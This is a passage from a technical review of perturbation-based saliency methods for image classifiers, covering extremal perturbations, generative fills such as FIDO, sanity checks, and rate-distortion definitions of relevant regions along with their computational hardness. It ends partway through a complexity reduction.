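Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so Kelly and colleagues call their sets only approximately minimal. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the minimum either. It may miss a good 10% mask and make it seem that the network needs 20% of the input.

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, observe that the 2019 method starts over for each area, so the mask can jump from one region to another as the area grows. They trained a small network for each picture that takes a pixel's position and the mask's area and returns the mask's value at that pixel, which makes masks of similar size resemble each other. Training takes about three minutes per picture. For some pictures, different random starting weights led to masks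 that did not overlap.

Byra and Skibbe then searched for several masks, penalising overlap with those already found. For a photograph of a boat, the first masks covered parts of the boat and later ones included water and sky. On 752 ImageNet photographs, the share of the mask lying on the labelled object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third. These figures do not measure how much of the score each mask preserves, so they do not establish that water alone is enough for the model to predict "boat".

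The word "smallest" also applies only to smooth masks. Trędowicz and colleagues, whose method does not force smoothness, found masks covering 1.0 to 1.7% of the picture that kept the average class probability between 0.85 and 0.96 on four networks. They tested only ten pictures, and a blurred copy of the image remained partly visible outside the mask. In one comparison on ten pictures, replacing the blur with grey lowered the average probability from 0.93 to 0.68. The smallest sufficient area evidently depends on the fill and the permitted shapes as well as the network.

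A weaker kind of minimality is easier to verify. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for sets of image segments that keep at least 90% of the original score, where no smaller subset of the same segments does. Checking this for a set of five segments takes at most 31 runs, one for each smaller subset, including the empty one. A single run can confirm that an extremal mask is sufficient, but checking that it is minimal would mean trying every smooth mask of smaller area.

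### Does the score rise with area?

If more evidence never lowered the network's score, a larger best mask would always score at least as high as a smaller one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi found that this held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs. They conclude that the network usually integrates evidence monotonically.

That figure makes the test look harder to pass than it is, because the test compares only areas below a*. With the six default areas, a photograph whose a* is 10% passes automatically, since 5% is the only smaller area and there is nothing to compare it with. A photograph whose a* is 20% passes if the 10% mask scores at least as high as the 5% mask. In the paper's main set of examples, three of the five photographs have an a* of 10% and the other two have 20%. The result would be more informative if the paper also reported how many photographs required several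 comparisons.

The score often cannot keep rising as the preserved area grows beyond a*. The best 15% of the porcupine photograph scores higher than the whole picture, so the score must drop at some point as the area grows from 15% to 100%. Hiding some pixels of the washbasin photograph described by Kelly and Chockler also raises the network's confidence.

### Results in the pointing game

The pointing game needs a single highest point, and a nearly binary mask doesn't have one. For the PASCAL VOC photographs, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi added up the masks for areas of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% and blurred the sum. For COCO, where objects are smaller, they used 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10%. A place that belongs to all four masks gets the highest value. The conference paper reports these hit rates, in per cent:

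| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 88.7 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| RISE | 87.3 | 88.9 | 50.7 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.6 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |

Extremal perturbations do far better than the plain gradient in all four columns but come first in only one. Grad-CAM beats them in the other three and needs a single backward pass instead of thousands of steps. The 2017 masks did much worse on COCO, but they were tested on a different network, GoogLeNet, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the new method.

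The comparison with RISE is not quite like for like, because the RISE figures come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who left out the VOC objects marked as difficult. In the preprint version, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi ran RISE themselves and averaged three runs of each method. They also changed their own objective from the conference version's hybrid, which rewards a high score inside the mask and a low score outside it, to preservation alone. In the preprint, extremal perturbations beat RISE in every column, with 88.0 against 86.9, 88.9 against 86.4, 51.5 against 50.8, and 56.5 against 54.7. The extremal perturbations result for VOC with ResNet50 rose by 2.6 points between the two versions, as much as the gap to RISE in the conference table. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

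### Randomising the network's weights

A heatmap can look sensible just because it follows the outlines in the picture, regardless of what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. The test can randomise each layer separately or randomise the layers cumulatively.

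Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi randomised VGG16's layers cumulatively, from last to first, and judged from pictures that the masks changed markedly. Trędowicz and colleagues later measured the change for their own preservation masks on 100 photographs. The masks for the trained and fully randomised networks had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions shared only 4% of their combined area.

That correlation is about as high as the one between the masks for two trained networks of different design, so some of the agreement between trained networks may come from the picture or the search rather than from shared evidence. The trained networks' regions did overlap more, however, sharing about 12% of their combined area.

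A method that searches for a high score can pass this test easily, because new weights change the score itself. A mask artefact would also pass, since it too depends on the particular weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the data. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation, a gradient method, passed the test just as the plain gradient did, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

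### Compact regions and scattered pixels

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) takes the restriction to smooth masks much further. Its mask is the inside of a single closed curve around a movable centre, described by 13 numbers in the default version. The mask therefore cannot form an artefact out of scattered marks. The method searches for a curve that keeps the network's internal description of the picture similar when only the inside is visible and makes it dissimilar when the inside is blurred.

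They compared these contours with extremal perturbations on 100 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO, using ResNet50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The figures give the share of the highlighted mass that lies on the labelled object or inside its box:

| Photographs and network | Extremal perturbations | Contours |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |
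| COCO, ResNet50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

Contours are ahead in three rows, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four. A separate measure checks whether hiding highly rated regions lowers the prediction. On ResNet50, extremal perturbations scored 0.091 and contours 0.050. The paper contradicts itself on DINO. Contours are ahead in the main table, with 0.045 against −0.052 for extremal perturbations, but behind in the appendix, with −0.033 against 0.010. So there is good reason to think that contours give tidy regions, but little reason to think that they show more accurately what the network relies on. They also cannot represent holes, and they fit elongated objects poorly.

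Compactness can also lower a mask's score in a test. Extremal perturbations did much worse than the masks of Trędowicz and colleagues in the test that kept only the top 10% of pixels. The test filled in the missing pixels by estimating them from their neighbours, so it could reconstruct much of the scene when the kept pixels were spread across the picture. In a control experiment on a smaller transformer, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels preserved 51.6%, while a solid box in the centre preserved 13.5%. The poor result for extremal perturbations therefore partly reflects their shape. In an insertion test that filled the hidden pixels with an average colour, the gap was narrower but still clear, with areas of 48.8% and 64.9%.

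### Masks on the channels inside a network

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also applied the area constraint inside a network, to a GoogLeNet layer that produces 528 channels, or feature maps, each a 14 × 14 grid of numbers. The mask multiplies each channel's whole grid by a single value, so a value of 0 switches the channel off. The area is then the number of channels kept. They tried 21 sizes from 1 to 528 and took the smallest at which the logit reached its original value.

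For a photograph of a Leonberg, a large dog breed, 25 channels were enough, fewer than 5% of the total. Photographs of an Ibizan hound and a dowitcher, a wading bird, needed only 10 each, and one of a bighorn sheep needed 35. This experiment directly tests which internal responses the answer depends on, which Zeiler and Fergus could only infer from their strongest feature maps.

People can't interpret a list of channel numbers, so Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also generated an image that strongly excites the selected channels in the same pattern as the photograph does. Comparing it with an image generated from all the channels shows which visual features the selection retains. They then averaged the masks over all validation photographs of a class to find the channel that mattered most for it. This was channel 466 for "chickadee" and channel 124 for "African elephant".

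The other 503 channels in the Leonberg example may still affect the score. Suppose the channels' effects were additive, with some together contributing +40 to the logit and the others −10, for a total of 30. A selection of channels contributing +30 would reach the original logit while omitting a quarter of the supporting evidence, because it also omits all the evidence against the class.

Switching a channel off sets all its values to zero. This is a milder change than painting part of a photograph black, because a channel in this layer is already zero wherever its pattern is absent. But an ordinary photograph is unlikely to zero out 503 whole channels at once, so the later layers are probably receiving a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

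## Filling the hidden region with plausible content: prediction difference analysis and FIDO

Covering a dog's face with a grey square shows how the network responds to a dog with a grey square for a face. Usually, though, we want to know how confident the network would be if it had not seen the face. Someone who sees only the dog's body expects a face above the collar, without knowing exactly which one. Prediction difference analysis and FIDO try to estimate the network's confidence without the face by filling the hidden region with content that could plausibly have been there.

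### Averaging over what could have been there

A classifier needs a complete picture, so we can't simply leave a region out. We can, however, fill it many times with different plausible contents and average the scores. Write x_K for the pixels that stay. The score without the hidden region is then

f(x_K) = Σ_h p(h | x_K) · f(x_K, h),

where h runs over all possible contents of the region and p(h | x_K) is the probability of each, given the rest of the picture. This averaging is called marginalisation. Suppose three faces could belong to the visible body, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network's probability for "pomeranian" is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 with each of them. The average is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65. If the original photograph scores 0.9, the importance of the face is 0.25.

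Covert and colleagues argue that only this way of removing a feature is consistent with the axioms of probability. If f is the probability of a class given the whole picture, the average is the probability of that class given only the visible part, which isn't true of the score for a picture with a grey square in it.

Nobody knows p(h | x_K) for photographs. A simpler version ignores the visible pixels and fills the hidden region with content copied from other photographs. Sarpong and Commey note that this is equivalent to sampling from p(h | x_K) only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. The copied content can therefore look about as unnatural as a grey square, for example when a piece of a kitchen appears in the middle of a dog.

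### Prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced prediction difference analysis in 2008, using the cheaper version and removing one feature at a time. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to image networks. Their version removes whole patches and takes the surrounding pixels into account:

1. Choose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and a larger patch of 14 × 14 around it, which leaves a border two pixels wide.
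2. Draw ten possible contents for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, a simple statistical model of how pixel values vary together, given the values in the border.
3. Run the network on each of the ten pictures and average the probability of the class.
4. Compare this average with the original probability.
5. Repeat for every position of the patch. The value of a pixel is the average over all the patches that contained it.

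For step 4 they use the weight of evidence,

WE = log₂ odds(original) − log₂ odds(patch removed), with odds = p / (1 − p).

Like the logit, this measure still shows lost evidence when the network is almost certain. It gives log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 when the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9, which is more than the 3.2 it gives when the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

A 224 × 224 image has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions for the hidden region, so drawing ten samples at each takes over 460,000 runs of the model. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG.

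The prediction difference analysis paper compared two ways of sampling content for the hidden region, using GoogLeNet on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. When the samples came from other images, the map for the saxophone marked pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. When the samples depended on the pixels bordering the hidden region, the maps concentrated more on the objects.

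Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a patch now gets a high value only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. If a network relies on the colour of brass, a patch in the middle of a smooth brass surface will still get a value near zero, because the fill is also brass. They expect better generative models to reduce the value of predictable pixels further, and consider this an improvement.

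### FIDO

Prediction difference analysis removes one patch at a time, so it can miss redundant evidence, just as the sliding square does. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead search for a whole region, as Fong and Vedaldi did, but fill the rest with a generative model. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability θ_u of keeping each pixel u:

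1. Set every θ_u to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of binary masks z. Each pixel is kept (z_u = 1) with probability θ_u and hidden (z_u = 0) otherwise.
3. For each mask, pass the kept pixels to the generative model, which returns a completed picture x̂. Combine the two into φ(x, z) = z·x + (1 − z)·x̂.
4. Run the classifier on the result and compute the score s, here the log-odds log p − log(1 − p).
5. Adjust all the θ_u to improve the objective, and repeat from step 2 for 300 batches.

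This takes about a minute per image on one graphics card. With 1 meaning kept, the two objectives are

deletion: min_θ E_z[ s(φ(x, z)) + λ·Σ_u (1 − z_u) ],

preservation: min_θ E_z[ −s(φ(x, z)) + λ·Σ_u z_u ].

The paper's printed objectives have the two size penalties swapped. The paper defines 1 as kept, so its printed preservation objective penalises hidden pixels, and keeping the whole picture would nearly always be the best solution. The printed penalties would be right if 1 meant hidden. In the corrected form, θ is the heatmap for the preservation game and 1 − θ is the heatmap for the deletion game.

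Step 5 needs a gradient, and binary masks don't provide one. Changing θ_u from 0.50 to 0.49 leaves most sampled masks exactly as they were. FIDO therefore replaces each binary value with a nearly binary one from the Concrete distribution, a standard continuous relaxation:

z_u = σ( [ ln(θ_u / (1 − θ_u)) + ln(ε / (1 − ε)) ] / T ),

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and T = 0.1. For θ_u = 0.5 and ε = 0.6, z_u is 0.98. Lowering θ_u to 0.45 with the same ε gives 0.89, so the mask now responds smoothly to θ. The resulting gradients are slightly biased, because the masks are not exactly binary.

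The generative model requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, but the 2017 method allows mask values in between, such as 0.4. Chang and colleagues tried adding the same generator to the 2017 search by using a threshold to make its masks binary. They scored the results on 1,000 photographs with Dabkowski and Gal's cropping test, which needs no fill. The 2017 search with the generator scored between 0.535 and 1.426, depending on the threshold (lower is better). FIDO scored −0.092 with the generator and 0.763 with blur, so both the random binary masks and the generator contributed.

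FIDO still uses a coarse grid of 56 × 56 values and a smoothness penalty. Without the penalty, the coarse grid removed many of the artefacts seen with a grey fill, but even with the generator's fill, a few small artefacts remained outside the object.

### Six fills compared

Chang and colleagues ran the preservation game on ResNet with six fills. Average colour, blur and noise take no account of which pixels are visible. The other three do. "Local" uses the average of the visible pixels in a 15 × 15 window, the variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network trained to complete pictures, and contextual attention is a stronger network trained against a second one that tries to distinguish its fills from real photographs. These are the results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs:

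| Fill | Cropping test (low is good) | Localisation error, % (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1 |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6 |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8 |
| Local | 0.543 | 46.7 |
| VAE | 0.433 | 50.2 |
| Contextual attention | −0.021 | 57.0 |

Contextual attention is the best fill on the first test and the worst on the second. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the selected regions, much as Fong and Vedaldi did for their masks. The cropping scores support this explanation, since even the labelled boxes score only 0.392.

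They also measured what share of each map lay outside the object's box, on 1,971 photographs. Contextual attention had the smallest share. They use this share as a proxy for artefacts, which fits poorly with their claim that FIDO usefully highlights context, such as the net around a tench in one photograph. Any part of the net outside the box would count as an artefact.

The third test used 1,533 correctly classified photographs. Chang and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance, filled the gaps with contextual attention and counted how many pixels it took to lower the log-odds by a given percentage. FIDO with contextual attention needed the fewest. They caution that it may be better adapted to this test, which uses the same generator, but note that FIDO with the local fill or the VAE also beat the three simpler fills. The shared generator is therefore unlikely to explain the whole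 advantage. The test may still favour contextual attention, the local fill and the VAE, because all three fill gaps from the surroundings, as the test does.

### Why deletion produced more artefacts

Chang and colleagues used the preservation game for most of their experiments because the deletion game gave more artefacts, especially when the hidden region was filled with the average colour. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because a mask can lower a class's score by raising the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, as adversarial examples do. Raising the score of one particular class, as preservation requires, is harder. They also suggest that background texture may be easier for a generator to fill in.

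*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* disputes the last point. Its experiments use the same contextual attention generator, which learned to fill holes from their surroundings, not to invent a scene around an isolated object. On 50 photographs of birds, the generator produced realistic scenery when the bird was hidden, but it pasted feathers and beaks into the background when everything except the bird was hidden.

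The paper therefore combines the generator with the deletion game. On a sample of 2,000 photographs, this method had a localisation error of 24.0%, compared with 27.9% for FIDO. With blur instead of the generator, the error was 24.4%, so most of the improvement over FIDO must come from other differences between the two searches.

### The generator may redraw the evidence

In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) deliberately use noise instead of generated fills. If a generator can restore a relevant part of the picture from what remains, a preservation mask does not need to keep that part, and the heatmap leaves out evidence that the network uses.

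The toy classifier, which scores 0.9 with the head and at least one wing and 0.1 otherwise, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a perfect generator has learned that these birds always appear whole, so it redraws the entire bird if any part is visible and draws empty sky if none is. Compare it with a blank fill that has no effect of its own:

| | Blank fill | Perfect generator |
|---|---|---|
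| Drop from hiding the head | 0.8 | 0 |
| Drop from hiding one wing | 0 | 0 |
| Drop from hiding the sky | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest deletion set | head | head and both wings |
| Smallest preserved set | head and one wing | any one part of the bird |

With the generator, the one-at-a-time heatmap is completely blank, although the classifier cannot recognise the bird without its head. The heatmap correctly shows that not having seen the head would leave the prediction unchanged, because the wings already imply that the head is there, but it is misleading about which patches the classifier uses.

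A real generator draws the right kind of head only some of the time. If it does so with probability q, the average score with the head hidden is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so the drop is 0.8(1 − q), or 0.32 for q = 0.6. The drop depends on both how much the classifier relies on the head and how hard the head is to predict, the two conditions Zintgraf and colleagues describe.

A grey fill can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the classifier's output drops by 0.1 whenever the picture contains a grey square, because no training picture contained one. The heatmap then gives 0.1 to the sky and to each wing, and 0.9 to the head. The generator correctly gives the sky 0 but wrongly gives the head 0 too. Another option is to keep the grey fill and correct the classifier's output for the effect of the square.

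*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports signs of both problems in photographs. A grey square of 53 × 53 pixels placed outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while a generated fill changed it by 0.04. In a photograph of a freight car, a smaller grey square over part of the car lowered the probability from 0.832 to 0.391. When a generator filled the same area instead, it redrew the missing part of the car, and the probability fell less. We cannot tell from the two drops alone how much of the larger one came from lost evidence and how much from the grey square itself.

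The generator does better when the mask covers the whole object, because no part of the object is left to copy. In the paper's test on 1,000 photographs of birds, a classifier recognised 92.3% of the untouched photographs. With the bird hidden, it recognised 26.4% when the fill was blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise. Blur and grey leave the bird's outline visible. Noise gave the lowest figure, but it may also disrupt the classifier's use of the rest of the picture.

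One of Chang and colleagues' results is consistent with both sides of the dispute. When they hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, the probability of the correct class stayed highest when the two generative networks filled the gaps. They regard this as a sign of good fills, since random gaps should not remove the object, but we would also expect it if the networks were redrawing the evidence.

### Credit for features the model ignores

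A realistic fill can also give credit to something the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they computed Shapley values by filling in missing features based on the known ones, body mass index still received credit because it helps predict the features the model uses. It received none when they filled in the missing features independently of the known ones.

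The same thing could happen in FIDO's preservation game. If the toy bird always appeared against one kind of sky, a good generator could draw the bird from the sky alone. The smallest preserved set could then be the sky, even though the classifier ignores it. Chang and colleagues take the net around the tench as context that the classifier uses, but the net may instead have helped the generator produce something fish-like. Filling everything outside the preserved region with noise would test this, because if the score stayed high, the generator could not be the reason.

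Chen and colleagues conclude that the right fill depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they simulated loan applicants who tried to lower their predicted risk of default by changing their most important features. Rankings from the independent fill worked much better than those from the conditional fill, because the independent fill assigns importance only to features that the bank's model uses. In a second experiment, the task was to find the 40 of 1,000 genes that determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional fill recovered more of these genes, because it also assigns importance to genes that the model doesn't use but that are correlated with those it does.

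People usually draw occlusion heatmaps for the first purpose, to find out what a particular network relies on. That favours Kolek and colleagues' side of the argument, but an unnatural fill can still mislead. The independent fill can create combinations of features that never occur, and a model's response to these may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### Recent generators

Better generators have made redrawing easier to observe. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, combine LIME, which hides random sets of image segments, with LaMa, a fast network for filling large holes. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but left a few of their edge pixels visible. LaMa redrew the rose hips from these pixels, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips, and the confidence fell.

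A drawback of widening is that it also hides parts of neighbouring segments. On 100 photographs, the average cropping score was −1.77 without widening, −1.82 with 3 pixels of widening and −1.69 with 8, compared with −1.63 for ordinary LIME. The ranking of the segments was slightly less stable between runs than with ordinary LIME. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the content of a hidden segment depends on which other segments are hidden.

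They also report that their altered pictures are much closer to real photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance of 6.7, compared with 30.5 for ordinary LIME. This distance compares statistics of a network's internal features for two sets of pictures. A generator that redrew every hidden object exactly would score close to 0, so a low distance doesn't show that the evidence has been removed.

One way to discourage redrawing is to tell the generator what to draw. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, do this to grade existing heatmaps. They hide the 10% to 50% of the picture that a heatmap ranks highest, then fill it using Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from text by gradually removing noise. The text asks for the classifier's second choice of class, and a heatmap does well if the classifier then switches to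 that class. This tests whether changing the region can turn the picture into a specific alternative, which is a narrower question than what the classifier would predict without having seen the region.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, filling removed pixels with zeros, blur or the average colour often failed to separate real heatmaps from random ones, whereas generated fills did separate them. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, a gradient method with scattered maps, ranked first with the older fills, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, did best with Stable Diffusion. Cohen and colleagues suspect that scattered holes disrupt the classifier whatever they cover. However, Stable Diffusion handles scattered pixels badly, so they first reduce each heatmap to patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which may itself favour compact maps. They remove no more than 50% of the image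 because beyond that the generator often adds another object.

Medical studies can also choose what fills the hidden region. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. The drop in score then measures how the prediction would change if that tissue looked healthy.

A diffusion model can introduce errors of its own. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find out which ones affect the descriptions that people and AI models write. It notes that the generator fills the gap with what it predicts should be there and may also change the picture outside the mask. The study therefore repeated the removals with a different type of generator, producing 1,306 new scenes. The main findings held, and the models still depended more than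 people on an object's size and central position, and less on whether the object was a person.

When a method that uses realistic content produces better heatmaps, the realism may not be the cause. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, studied integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a series of pictures leading from a reference image to the input. Recent versions use generative models to produce the series. Across three datasets and two classifiers, a straight blend from random noise to the photograph matched or beat both generative models they tested. They attribute much of the earlier improvement to replacing the usual black reference image with noise, a change introduced at the same time as the generative models.

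Integrated gradients doesn't hide a region, so this result doesn't directly apply to masks. Chang and colleagues' comparison also avoids the same confusion, because it keeps FIDO's search fixed and changes only the fill. In that comparison, contextual attention clearly beat noise on the cropping test.

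## The rate-distortion definition of a relevant region

The region found in the preservation game depends on the fill and on how high the score has to stay. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, observe that nobody had formally defined what makes a feature relevant to a classifier's decision. They call a set of features relevant if the score stays nearly constant when random values replace all the others. Adapting a question from the theory of data compression, they ask how small such a set can be for a given allowed change in the score.

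### Sending part of a picture

Lossy compression, as in a JPEG file, discards part of the data, so the reconstruction only approximates the original. The rate is the number of bits in the compressed version. The distortion is the expected error of the reconstruction, usually the squared difference from the original. Accepting more distortion allows a lower rate. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the lowest possible rate for each level of distortion.

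*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) uses a story to apply the rate-distortion idea to classifiers. Alice has a picture that a network classifies as "monkey", and she may send Bob only a limited number of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the same network. Alice should send the pixels that bring Bob's result closest to hers. The rate is the number of pixels sent instead of the number of bits, and the distortion is the difference between the network's outputs instead of between the pictures, so Bob's picture may look nothing like a monkey to a person.

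Let x be an input with d features, S the set of features to keep, and y a random input that agrees with x on S and takes random values everywhere else. The distortion of S is

D(S) = E[ ½·(f(x) − f(y))² ],

where the average runs over the random values. The rate-distortion function is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most e:

R(e) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ e }.

Keeping every feature gives a distortion of 0, so some set always qualifies. If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, D(S) is half the probability that the random values change its answer. A set that preserves the answer with probability at least δ is called δ-relevant, and its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2.

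### The toy classifier with random bits

The toy classifier scores 0.9 when the head c and at least one of the wings a and b are present, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the random fill makes each hidden patch appear or stay blank with equal probability, independently of the others. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.64. D(S) is half the expected squared error, so it equals 0.32 times the probability that the score falls.

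| Kept set S | Probability that the score stays at 0.9 | D(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 0.20 |
| d | 3/8 | 0.20 |
| a | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| a, b | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| c | 3/4 | 0.08 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 |

The smallest sets in this table give the rate-distortion function:

| Permitted distortion e | R(e) | A smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 0 | none |
| from 0.08 up to 0.20 | 1 | c |
| below 0.08 | 2 | a, c |

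R(e) is a size, and more than one region of that size may qualify. At e = 0.05, both {a, c} and {b, c} qualify, and at e = 0.17, the head or either wing qualifies on its own.

The function also depends on the fill, even with the same classifier. With a blank fill, keeping only the head scores 0.1, the same as keeping nothing, so R(e) jumps straight from 0 to 2. With the random fill, keeping only the head gets an intermediate score, because at least one wing appears by chance three times out of four. The perfect generator from the previous section redraws the whole bird from any one part, which lowers R(0) from 2 to 1.

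*In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) questions whether randomly filled inputs are close enough to the training data for a low distortion to be informative. The score may stay the same only because the network never learned a sensible response to such inputs. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta nevertheless prefer Gaussian noise to fills adapted to the data, though the definition works with either kind of fill.

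### A preservation game with a random fill

Searching over sets is a combinatorial problem, so Macdonald and colleagues replace S with a mask m whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With n as the random fill, their objective is

min_m λ·Σ_u m(u) + E_n[ ½·(f(x) − f(m·x + (1 − m)·n))² ].

Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, written with a fixed fill r and without its smoothness terms, is

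min_m λ·Σ_u m(u) − f(m·x + (1 − m)·r).

The preservation game and the 2019 objective both penalise the total amount kept and favour a high score after everything else is replaced. The 2019 objective averages over many fills and measures the change in the score instead of rewarding the score itself. This second difference matters when masking raises the score, as it does in Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, from 0.6 to 0.757. That rise is a gain in the preservation game but a distortion of 0.012 under the squared error, which therefore favours masks that reproduce the original confidence over masks that exaggerate it.

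The squared error also penalises inconsistency between fills. It splits into

D = ½·(f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½·Var[f(y)].

When only the toy's head is kept, the average score is 0.7. The first term is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 and the second is 0.06, so most of the distortion comes from the variation between fills. RISE also gives the head 0.7 because it averages the same scores, but it doesn't measure their variance.

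Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, explicitly link the 2019 method to the 2017 paper, but their wording can be confusing because they call both of Fong and Vedaldi's searches "deletion games". They identify the 2019 method with the search for the largest region that can be deleted without much effect on the score. This is the preservation game, since deleting the largest such region leaves the smallest region that is enough to maintain the score. The review by Samek and colleagues describes meaningful perturbation as a search for the largest drop in the score, and says it was later embedded in a rate-distortion framework. That framework fits the preservation game, but not the search they describe.

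The deletion game would need the opposite signs, because it penalises the amount hidden and favours a large change in the score, while the rate-distortion objective penalises the amount kept and favours a small change. In the toy classifier, the deletion game hides the head. The rate-distortion objective keeps the head, hides one wing and the sky if very little distortion is allowed, and never measures the effect of hiding the head alone.

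The weight λ determines which point of the rate-distortion function the search targets. If the toy mask can only keep or hide whole patches, the loss is 0.20 for keeping nothing, 0.08 + λ for keeping the head, and 2λ for keeping the head and a wing. The search therefore keeps the head and a wing if λ is below 0.08, only the head if λ is between 0.08 and 0.12, and nothing if λ is above 0.12.

### Why finding the smallest set is hard

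Macdonald and colleagues prove two theorems for the case where the features are yes/no, the classifier outputs 0 or 1, and the fill consists of fair coin tosses. Most of the proofs are in a companion paper, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019). Any such classifier, written as a logical circuit, can be expressed as a neural network of moderate size, so the results apply to neural networks in general.

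The first theorem concerns the question of whether a δ-relevant set with at most k features exists. For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, this question is complete for a class of problems called NP^PP, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class. The name reflects two separate difficulties:

- **Finding a set (NP).** There are 2^d possible sets to try. NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may take very long.
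- **Checking a set (PP).** Here even the check is hard. With 100 hidden features there are 2^100 fills, and we need to know whether the share that preserves the answer is at least δ. PP contains problems of this kind, such as deciding whether more than half of all possible coin tosses lead to "yes".

Checking a set becomes easy if we accept a small margin, for example by only distinguishing sets that preserve the answer with probability at least 0.9 from those that preserve it with probability below 0.8. Wäldchen and colleagues show that 220 random fills are then enough to decide correctly with probability at least two thirds, and repeating the test makes it more reliable. The search for a set remains hard even with this margin.

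The second theorem shows that even approximating the smallest set is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0. Keeping all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so no such algorithm can guarantee much better than that. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P = NP would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt.

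For d = 50,176, the number of pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and α = 0.1, the factor is about 17,000. An algorithm with that guarantee could return about 34,000 pixels when two were enough. This example only illustrates the scale, since the theorem is about how the factor grows with d.

#### The reduction from satisfiability

The proof shows that a good approximation algorithm could solve satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. Satisfiability asks whether a logical formula can be made true by switching its variables on or off. Take a formula with three variables, u, v and w, and let δ = 0.9. Build a classifier with 1,016 features as follows:

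1. Replace each variable with five copies, and count the variable as on only if all five copies are on. This takes 15 features.
2. Add 1,001 extra switches.
3. Let the classifier answer "yes" if the formula is true or if all the extra switches are on.

The input to explain has every feature on, so the answer is "yes" for any formula. We look for a small set of features that preserves this answer.

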